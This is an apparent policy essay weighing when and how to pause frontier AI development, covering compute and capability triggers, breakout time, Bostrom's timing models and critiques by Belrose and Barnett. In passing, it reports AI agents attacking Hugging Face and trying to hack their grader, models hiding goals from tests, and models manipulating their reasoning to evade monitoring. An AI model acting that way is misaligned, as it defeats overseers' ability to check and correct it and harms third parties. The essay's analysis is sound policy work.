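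The agents improved the scores for all ten failures without making the model less capable. Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on tests the researchers had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models more than four times larger. This matters for a late pause because methods that worked only on the model in the experiment would be of little use for the next one. Part of the agents' advantage may come from how many attempts they can make, but that would still be an advantage during a pause.

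These results show that AI is already good at alignment problems where progress can be scored, but the failures that worry Kokotajlo most may not be among them. He points out that a capable AI with bad goals could recognise its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, and a method that raised its score on a deception test might only teach it to pass the test. Tests have already missed some misalignment. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

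Plan A also depends on very large numbers of AIs working together. Another Anthropic study found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The guards and monitors in Plan A could catch some of the resulting bad behaviour, but they would help less if the AI researchers made mistakes that nobody noticed.

Nate Soares of MIRI expects such mistakes. In comments collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says people working with AIs on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion will likely be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that people would push ahead anyway. He still calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to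 shut down development. On his view, studying human-level AI would be useful mainly for finding out that the project should stop, which is a weaker reason to build it than the one given in Plan A.

### Whether AI speeds up capability research as much

The same agents can also make AI more capable. Anthropic noted in April that its most advanced models were already helping to build their successors, and asked whether they could do as much for alignment researchers. The August experiment compared AI with people on alignment tasks, so it doesn't show whether AI helps alignment as much as it helps capability. Trying a method, testing it and keeping what works isn't specific to safety, and TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) covered the study as an early look at AI systems training other AI systems. Dickens expects capability research to gain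 more because its results are easier to measure.

If he is right, stronger AI without an agreement would probably make things worse, because companies would use most of it to get ahead. Plan A recognizes the same danger, and the deal it proposes is largely meant to prevent it. With a limit on capability in force, governments could direct most of the AI researchers to alignment, and Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years spent on it. The objection is therefore stronger against a plan in which one careful company races ahead and stops at the last minute than against Plan A. It still applies to the years before the deal, when progress that makes AI useful for safety research also leaves governments less time to reach an agreement.

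The 2026 experiments also weaken one reason for waiting. If today's models can already beat people at some kinds of alignment research, a pause that began now and left existing models in use would provide part of the help that supporters of a late pause are waiting for. However, today's models haven't shown that they can do research that has no score, such as working out whether a system is hiding its goals. Someone who thinks only much stronger AI can do this still has a good reason to wait, but would also have to explain how people could check its answers.

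## The case for preparing now and pausing when a trigger is met

A trigger lets governments prepare for a pause without fixing its date. Supporters don't want to halt AI for years over systems that turn out to be harmless, but they want talks to begin before a dangerous system exists. Most of what the leading AI companies proposed in 2026 follows this approach, though the companies have said much more about the preparations than about the trigger.

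### The conditional pause of 2023

The idea goes back to a week-long online debate in 2023 about pausing AI, in which one contributor argued for a "conditional pause". Regulators would make a developer stop improving its AI once a system reached a set level of risk on standard tests, with some room for error. The developer could continue only after producing enough evidence that the harm would not occur. The contributor preferred this to an unconditional pause, such as a ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

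A conditional pause starts later, so safety researchers have stronger models to study while it lasts. The contributor tentatively expected it to last longer too, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. It should also be easier to enact, since nobody has to stop anything they are already doing and most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system.

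The contributor conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain, harder to game and less likely to start too late. To avoid starting too late, the contributor suggested setting a low threshold for the pause, such as an AI agent passing ten of the tasks designed by ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR.

Another participant replied that making a pause conditional does not shorten the time needed to arrange it. Negotiators were at best a year from having anything in place, and nuclear talks between two countries take years to start and another three or four to finish. This participant had suggested starting a pause in two years and was willing to make it conditional, because they expected the remaining alarms to go off before then anyway. The two agreed on more than it first seemed, because a condition set low enough to be safe might not delay a pause by much.

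### Building the off switch

Preparing now means building the "off switch" that MIRI has asked governments for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a switch might consist of. Its proposed Compute Pause Button would temporarily halt training runs above a set size. Most of the button's eleven mechanisms come from MIRI researchers.

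Some of the mechanisms would be built into the chips. A chip could be limited to a set number of operations, need its licence renewed periodically to keep working, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could join thousands of them for a large training run. Others would track the hardware. Sellers would have to check who their customers are, and a global registry would record where the chips went. Governments would also need legal powers, such as export controls and production quotas.

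Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation. Lawmakers write the tax code, employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can avoid it, and auditors check afterwards. A pause needs all three, because people will quietly get round the rules if nobody audits them, and auditors need clear rules to check against.

The system needed to enforce a global pause doesn't exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of its mechanisms, especially those that alter chips, aren't ready to deploy, and they don't assume that governments have the will to build it. If a trigger were met next year, governments could do little except order the companies on their own soil to stop.

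### What the companies and their staff asked for in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made the case for preparation. The company wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development, and promised to help build the systems this would require. Those systems would have to let developers verify that others had really stopped and that nobody was using the agreement to get ahead in secret. If such systems existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause, provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

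Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it named none of these. It pointed out that countries have built verification for other technologies, as they did for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that this took decades, and wrote, "We don't have that long."

Some critics doubted that Anthropic was serious. Outlook Business reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, and had its expected stock market listing in mind. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused it of warning about AI and then racing ahead anyway. Anthropic could have answered both critics well by naming the condition under which it would stop, though a condition that bound only Anthropic would do little for the rest of the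 world.

OpenAI followed within days, calling for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. OpenAI did not say how to determine when a slowdown was needed.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and they did not specify what would make a slowdown necessary. Leaving that open probably helped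 people who disagree about timing to sign the same text.

Pachocki (2026) went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that developers should scale up AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows. Companies already have voluntary policies that tie stronger models to stronger safeguards, and he wants these to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes companies will often slow down voluntarily. One such bar could be a capability limit that developers may not cross until they can monitor their systems better.

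Pachocki gives no number, but his reasoning suggests that the condition is close to being met. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning. He reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing anything down. He also believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Some of the next models might fail a safety bar that required reliable monitoring.

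Amodei published his three steps later that month. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators. None of the steps depends on a trigger, because he wants progress to slow now.

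He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, and that studying the alignment of that year's models was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Now that researchers can learn so much from current models, he expects even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability to greatly reduce the danger.

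Amodei's November essay contains two things closer to a trigger: a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that the company would find this out and then stop. Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met, and it would lose a great deal of money by deciding that it had.

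### Training compute as the trigger

The size of a training run is the easiest trigger for outsiders to measure. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour it for this reason, and because it can stop a system before it is built. They cite two thresholds from existing regulatory proposals, 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. Crossing these thresholds brings closer scrutiny under those proposals, but a treaty could require a halt.

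Inspectors would work out the size of a run from the registry and the data centre's records. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed. The limit on cluster size therefore gives a more useful warning than the limit on a run's total compute, because inspectors can see a building of that size long before anyone switches it on.

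A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would trigger a global pause far too early for anyone who wants to wait, because developers passed it years ago. A higher threshold could also trigger a pause too early, since a wasteful training run for a harmless model can use as much computing as an efficient run for a dangerous one.

The threshold can also trigger a pause too late as training methods improve. Suppose governments set the threshold at a tenth of the computing they expect a dangerous system to require. The contributor to the 2023 debate assumed that this requirement falls by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. At that rate, a tenfold margin disappears in two years and a hundredfold margin in four, after which a developer could build the dangerous system without crossing the threshold. Inspectors may also be unable to find small runs.

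Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the limit regularly, as the European Commission can do for thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. The panel would watch for models that match the previous best performance with less computing, and lower the limit when it found them. This seems sensible, but the panel would learn about a better method only after somebody had used it, and would not lower the limit in response to a method kept secret.

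### Measured capabilities

Tests of what a system can do measure something closer to what people fear. The 2023 contributor gave an example, borrowed from ARC Evals, of testing whether an AI system can copy itself and keep itself running without human help. The developer would have to pause when the system could complete 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability.

*Coordinated Pausing* addresses the problem that one developer's failed test is of little use if its rivals carry on. It describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In a stronger version, developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions. In another, one auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all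 agree to pause if any model fails. The strictest version legally requires both testing and pausing.

Amodei asked for part of this in June 2026. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency to have the power to block any model that fails. He compares this to how the American aviation regulator inspects aircraft. A treaty could use the same tests to start a pause, which would go further than blocking one model.

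Supporters of capability triggers and supporters of compute triggers disagree about whether to decide before or after a model is trained. The 2023 contributor thought it important to judge a model after training, because only then can anyone see what it does. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop it before training, because by the time a test finds something terrible, somebody already has the system and could lose control of it or have it stolen. The central question is how bad it would be for one such system to exist under guard for a few weeks. That was presumably not very bad for the systems of 2023, but it is harder to say the same about a system that can break out of computer networks.

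A capability trigger fires too early when a system does well on tests but can't do the real tasks, and the trigger's supporters are willing to accept this error. Several things could make it fire too late. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Pachocki notes that training improves easily measured abilities faster than others, and that it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a system is. Systems may also interfere with the measurement. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they also tried, by Amodei's account, to hack the program that graded their performance.

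Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests as the main trigger because of unknown dangers, but they would use broad tests to keep the compute limit up to date. This looks like the better arrangement if the limit starts well below the danger level, because a testing error would then shift the limit a little rather than determine on its own whether anyone stops.

### How much of AI research AI does

Full recursive self-improvement worries the companies more than any single ability, and Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to prevent it. If the trigger were full recursive self-improvement itself, a pause would not begin until AI was doing 100% of the work of developing AI. A prudent trigger would be set lower, but the share a company reports depends heavily on what it counts.

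By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase. A trigger set at 80% of code would have been met that spring, though Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality. OpenAI measures working time instead, and in September its research organisation was using 3.1 days of machine work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Machines were therefore doing about three quarters of the total days of work, though a day of machine work may accomplish less than a day of human work.

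The figure for judgment is much lower. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step and asked its models what they would do. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. People still set the direction of the research, and by this measure that work is not yet fully automated.

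A pause triggered by the share of code that AI writes could begin too early, because the code still left to people may be the part that matters. Waiting for full automation would almost certainly be too late. Anthropic argues that AI progress would speed up even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, because each researcher could direct far more work. Once about 95% of the work was automated, the last few per cent might take months, while governments were still checking the figures.

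They would have good reason to ask, since the companies produce the figures themselves and Anthropic used Claude as the judge in its own tests. Embedded evaluators could check the figures, but thezvi says the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Nobody has a reliable way to get such figures from a secret government laboratory, so this trigger suits an agreement among known companies better than one among rival states.

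### A serious incident

The attack on Hugging Face has already forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had no published threshold for such a pause and made the decision after the attack.

A treaty would need to define the incident in advance, and the obvious measure, damage done, could trigger the pause too late. Amodei writes that the attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so it would not have met a threshold of, say, a billion dollars. Yet he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With a damage threshold, the pause would begin only after this second event, which it should prevent.

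The alternative is to define the incident by what the system did, such as attacking targets outside its task, however much damage it caused. An incident in July 2026 would have met this definition. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, so the trigger could be met very often, and governments that had to halt the world's AI development each time would soon stop doing so. The trigger would also depend on someone reporting the incident. A company that expects its report to stop all its work has a reason not to report, and a state with a secret programme has a stronger one.

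The most concrete rule of this kind is in a proposal published in September 2026, which is also the fullest attempt to say at what level a pause should be set. If anyone releases an AI model above the permitted level in a form that others can download and run, the authority overseeing the pause would cut the number of chips that any one organisation may hold. This rule tightens a pause already in force, which is easier than starting one because the inspectors are in place and the response is already fixed.

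### Breakout time

That proposal was written quickly so that it could be published before the Trump–Xi summit that month. Its central idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The negotiators of that deal set the limits low enough that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make a bomb if it broke the rules, would be at least a year, so that other countries would have time to notice and respond.

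For AI, the breakout time would be the time needed to get from the most capable systems a pause permits to dangerous ones. The author counts a system as dangerous if it can improve itself fully autonomously or enable biological attacks on people. The limit on permitted systems should be low enough that a skilled, well-funded team breaking the rules would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous one.

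The limit has to be well below the danger level because a stronger AI model speeds up work on its successor, whereas a pound of enriched uranium doesn't make the next pound any quicker to enrich. The author therefore expects the step from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI to take less time than the step from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might be harmless in itself and still let a violator build dangerous AI before inspectors noticed.

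The same effect makes the breakout time hard to estimate, so the author asks for more than Iran's one year. The aim is a true breakout time of at least a year, because governments and other institutions react slowly. If officials' estimate is three times too long, they still have a year if they estimated three years, but only four months if they estimated one.

How long a breakout takes depends on how capable the permitted models are and how many chips a violator can gather. Governments can therefore permit stronger models if they allow fewer chips, or more chips if they permit only weaker models. For example, a pause might have about the same breakout time if it allowed GPT-6 and a maximum of N chips for each organisation, or if it allowed only Claude Fable 5.0, a somewhat weaker model from Anthropic, and 2N chips. Companies that wanted to keep their best products would have to accept having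 fewer chips.

The permitted level could also fall during the pause. Suppose the limit is model 8, which is 20% more powerful than model 7, and somebody leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority should then consider ordering the destruction of model 8 and lowering the limit to model 7. If the compute ceiling stayed fixed, the leak would shorten the breakout time.

As of autumn 2026, the author believes that AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself at current rates, which is at or below the proposal's target. The author's instinct is therefore that companies should destroy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

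Even this might not be enough. The author estimates that the best freely downloadable models, which no authority can recall, are six to eight months behind the leaders. Setting everyone back to that level would add about six to eight months, making the breakout time 18 to 32 months at current rates. The rest of a three-year margin would have to come from limits on chips, which would slow a violator well below the current rate.

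Iran's deal is a weaker precedent for an AI agreement in one respect that the author doesn't discuss. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch a ship carry it away, whereas a company that deletes a model may have kept a copy. A state would have to trust its rival or inspect more thoroughly than any existing agreement allows. The author reasonably says that the Iran deal broke down mostly for reasons unrelated to its design, but an AI agreement would face political pressures too.

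The author uses breakout time to decide how strict a pause should be, but governments could also use it to decide when to start one. They would monitor the estimate and stop development when it fell to three years. Anyone who accepts the author's figures should then want to stop now, and would disagree with Grace and MIRI mainly about how to describe the reason. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is six years away at current rates would start the pause in about three years, or a little later, since a violator would have fewer chips than today's leading companies. Governments might need roughly that long to build the inspections, so even on this forecast they could not delay that work.

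## The case for a short pause or none

A pause of ten years makes sense if delay does little harm compared with the danger it averts. Some people think delay would do great harm, because advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing. Others expect a long pause to make safety research worse, or never to end. Both groups want governments to pause for a few months or years, or not at all.

The most detailed calculation is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal. The patient may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but can also wait too long.

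### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent most of these deaths.

His simplest case is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without it. If the launch goes well, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, each person's expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

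This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Discounting matters almost as much. When Bostrom values each future year 3% less than the one before, his formulas imply a limit of about 44%, because people then care much less about the later centuries they might live through.

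Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would then justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that adding up life-years leaves out much of what they care about.

### How long to wait while the risk falls

Governments can also delay a launch while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's next model, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting (one in 40), and safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The best delay in years is

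t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.0007). If research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105. Starting from a 50% risk, the best delay is then ln(0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243) / 0.105, or about 9.4 years.

Rearranging the formula gives the best time to launch, which is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the benefit of another year of research. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level. The second column of the table is calculated from this expression, and the delays are Bostrom's.

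| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk | Delay from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays occur when research moves at an intermediate speed. Very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow research makes it pointless unless the risk is extremely high.

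The best delay also depends on how future years are valued and who gets priority. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the delay drops to 6.7 years. It then rises to 8.4 years if each extra year matters less the longer someone has already lived. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, so giving them priority also shortens the delay.

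One of Bostrom's inputs probably overstates the harm of waiting. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population, roughly a third of the 2.5% in his model. He assumes a constant death rate based on a 40-year life expectancy, but most people alive today are young and unlikely to die soon. At 0.8%, and with 10% progress, it would be best to launch once the risk fell to about 6%, rather than the 19% his figures give. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best delay probably lies between those implied by the two rates.

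### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the future into a period before AGI exists and a period in which it exists but nobody has deployed it at full scale. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, and he assumes the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once it exists, they can study it and use it in their work. He assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for a little under four months, 25% a year for the following year, then 5–10% a year and eventually 2%.

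If AGI existed today with a 50% risk, the best pause under Bostrom's slower set of assumptions would last 1.3 years, exactly as long as the two periods of fast risk reduction. By then the risk would have fallen to 0.5 × 0.3^0.3 × 0.75, or about 26%, and he would launch, because further research would reduce it too slowly to justify the deaths during a longer pause. The best pause would be under four months with a starting risk of 5%, and 6.3 years with 80%.

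Bostrom also considers the case where someone can bring AGI forward. If AGI is five years away and the risk is 50%, he finds that the best plan is to reach it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead by taking extra precautions, since it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he admits that nobody is clearly ahead and that any lead is only a few months. If the United States and China were level, he could imagine them suspending large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. This global pause would begin at about the same time as Plan A's but would probably be much shorter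 than Plan A's five years.

### If future generations count

In Bostrom's calculation, the harm from waiting is mostly deaths that would happen anyway. Someone who cares equally about future generations would ask how likely humanity is to die out from another cause during the delay. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs that danger against the progress of safety research. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the model implies that developers should wait until the risk is below 1%. That takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's calculation.

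Bostrom himself reached a similar conclusion in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, where he argued that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worth it to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects that Bostrom's essay treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that civilisation would be just as valuable after a very long delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also argues against giving extinction risk a special status that lets it override ordinary policy analysis.

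In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom's 2026 paper is wrong even about people alive today. He points out that they care about what happens after they die, and guesses that most would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

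In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be part of a better view. He added that governments spend much less on future generations than on present ones. Another participant cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

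These replies show that most people aren't willing to sacrifice everything for the distant future, but most may still give it some weight. Giving it even modest weight favours a longer pause than Bostrom's, since his pauses are short mainly because of the deaths that occur during each year of delay. The paper is therefore better evidence about the harm of delay than about when to launch.

### If safety research can make progress before AGI

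The advice to hurry towards AGI depends on safety research being slow until AGI arrives. In the five-year example, if the risk fell by 10% a year outside the two fast periods instead of 5%, the best launch would be 11 months early instead of 3.7 years early. In the 2026 Anthropic experiments, AI agents beat human researchers on alignment tasks that can be scored, which suggests that safety research may already have sped up somewhat. If it has, there is less reason to hurry.

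*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses a different model to test when a pause should begin. The model runs from the point where AI can automate software engineering until it outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, figures that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 12-month pause that moves research computing to safety work helps most at the start of this period, when it cuts the risk to 15%.

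In Gan's model, waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months and half of what researchers learn early on is useless for later models. In that case, the best time to start is about nine months in, and waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points, from 30% to 27%.

The two models disagree partly because Bostrom puts all the danger at the moment of launch, while Gan also counts the danger of building and running each model along the way. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early therefore protects more of the development process. Bostrom also assumes a much bigger jump in safety research once AGI exists than Gan does, from 5% to 70% a year, which is more than twenty times as fast. Both sets of numbers are assumptions, and no experiment has yet measured how much an extra year of safety research reduces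 the risk of catastrophe. Gan's pause also begins when AI is already close to human level, so the result is evidence against waiting until the last minute but doesn't show that governments should pause today.

### If a late pause cannot be enforced

Hurrying to AGI is much riskier if the pause afterwards never happens. In the five-year example, with a 50% risk today that falls by 5% a year before AGI, hurrying leaves a risk of about 26% if developers then pause for 1.3 years, and 50% if they don't. Taking the full five years leaves a risk of about 20% with a pause and about 39% without one. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's advice should therefore want a pause agreement in place before speeding up.

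Whether rival states could keep such a pause depends partly on how quickly one of them could cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines a pause between two countries, with one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries' computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating would take more and more monitoring.

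In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come at 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement wouldn't be worth signing at all. The scenario is invented, but it suggests that a pause of 1.3 years might hold where one of six years would not, which is an argument for a short pause.

### How a pause could do harm

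Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or campaigning for one, could leave the world worse off. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into the military if the pause exempts national security. Governments could impose rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Enforcing the pause could require a system of control that makes the future more authoritarian. A pause meant to be brief could turn into a permanent ban.

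One reader replied that much of this list describes pauses that fail, which is a reason to design one well. The reader added that controls on nuclear material haven't led to global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. The first point is fair but incomplete, because governments have to choose among the pauses they can get. The second is strongest for a pause that begins soon, while training a dangerous system still takes a large data centre.

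### Belrose on research without new models

Bostrom would still pause briefly, but the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argued against any pause in the 2023 online debate about pausing AI. She reasoned that alignment researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought developers could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would learn little more from them.

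She thought history supported her view. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and worked on theory, philosophy and toy problems. By her account, most of that work turned out to be useless or misleading. The most useful technique of the following years, training models on human ratings of their answers, also made them better products. She therefore doubted that alignment research could make much progress while capability research was paused.

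Most of her essay assumed a pause that left some countries out. She also opposed a global pause, because she thought enforcing it would make permanent tyranny too likely.

Developers went on to build far stronger models, and researchers have learned things from them that they could not have learned from GPT-4. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated in large numbers, supports her claim that some problems appear only in capable systems. But she also expected ordinary training to remove secret plans almost automatically, because it adjusts every part of the model directly. The attack fits less well with that expectation, and Anthropic's audits did not reveal how badly misaligned some of its models were.

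Her argument is also weaker against a pause now than it was in 2023, because researchers would have much stronger models than GPT-4 to work with. They would eventually run out of things to learn from those models, but nobody knows whether that would take one year or ten.

### Barnett on pauses that never end

Barnett, writing in the same debate, was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. His main worry was that it wouldn't stay brief. He estimated a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

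He sorted past moratoria into those that scientists or governments soon lifted and those that led to lasting bans. The first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. The second includes the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which led to a treaty banning them in 1963, and many countries' moratoria on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, after the Fukushima accident, was supposed to last three months, but the country went on to close its last reactors in 2023.

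Barnett expected an AI pause to fall into the second group by default. If companies had to prove a system safe before continuing, they might not manage it for decades, since the system could be hiding its intentions. People who feared for their jobs would also have a reason to extend the pause. Bostrom adds that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, so each new generation of leaders could postpone the launch again.

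A handful of examples can't show how often moratoria become permanent. The nuclear testing moratorium also didn't lead directly to a treaty, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the treaty came two years later. The lasting bans mostly cover activities that few businesses needed, whereas companies would be eager to restart AI development. Germany is the closest parallel, since it gave up a valuable industry, but it could do that without persuading its rivals to do the same.

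Barnett's deeper objection was that a pause lasting decades would probably need a worldwide police state, because training advanced AI would eventually become cheap enough for small groups. He accepted that such a state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the arguments for a catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved. The incidents of 2026, in which real systems attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, have weakened that last point, though they don't show that a catastrophe is near.

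No government has imposed even a short pause, so his forecast is untested. Proposed pauses have grown longer, as he expected, from six months in the 2023 open letter to the Berkeley group's ten years and the Sanders–Casar bill's permanent ban on superintelligence. However, he also expected every relevant country to regulate AI anyway, and the Trump administration has mostly resisted regulation.

Conditions for ending a pause could answer part of his worry. A treaty could expire on a set date unless the parties renewed it, as New START did, so those who wanted to continue the pause would have to secure a renewal. That would suit Bostrom's pause of a year or two. People who think alignment may take decades would see an automatic end date as the main danger, because the pause could expire before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

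## How cheap AGI can become before a pause cannot be enforced

A pause holds only while anyone building AGI alone would need an operation so large that inspectors would find it. Better methods make that operation smaller every year, so a pause can fail long before the end date governments set. Once a state or company could build AGI at a site that inspectors can't count on finding, the other parties would have little reason to believe that everyone had stopped.

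### How small a site inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tried to work out how small that site could be. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, and Koopmanschap helped design the Compute Pause Button. They sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements and found that enforcement requires inspectors to do three things: stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

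Monitoring known chips still works as dangerous AI gets cheaper, but it becomes more expensive because more people could break the rules. Inspectors check each chip individually, using cameras, power readings and repeat runs of the work its owner declared. If they still have doubts, they can cut power to the whole building.

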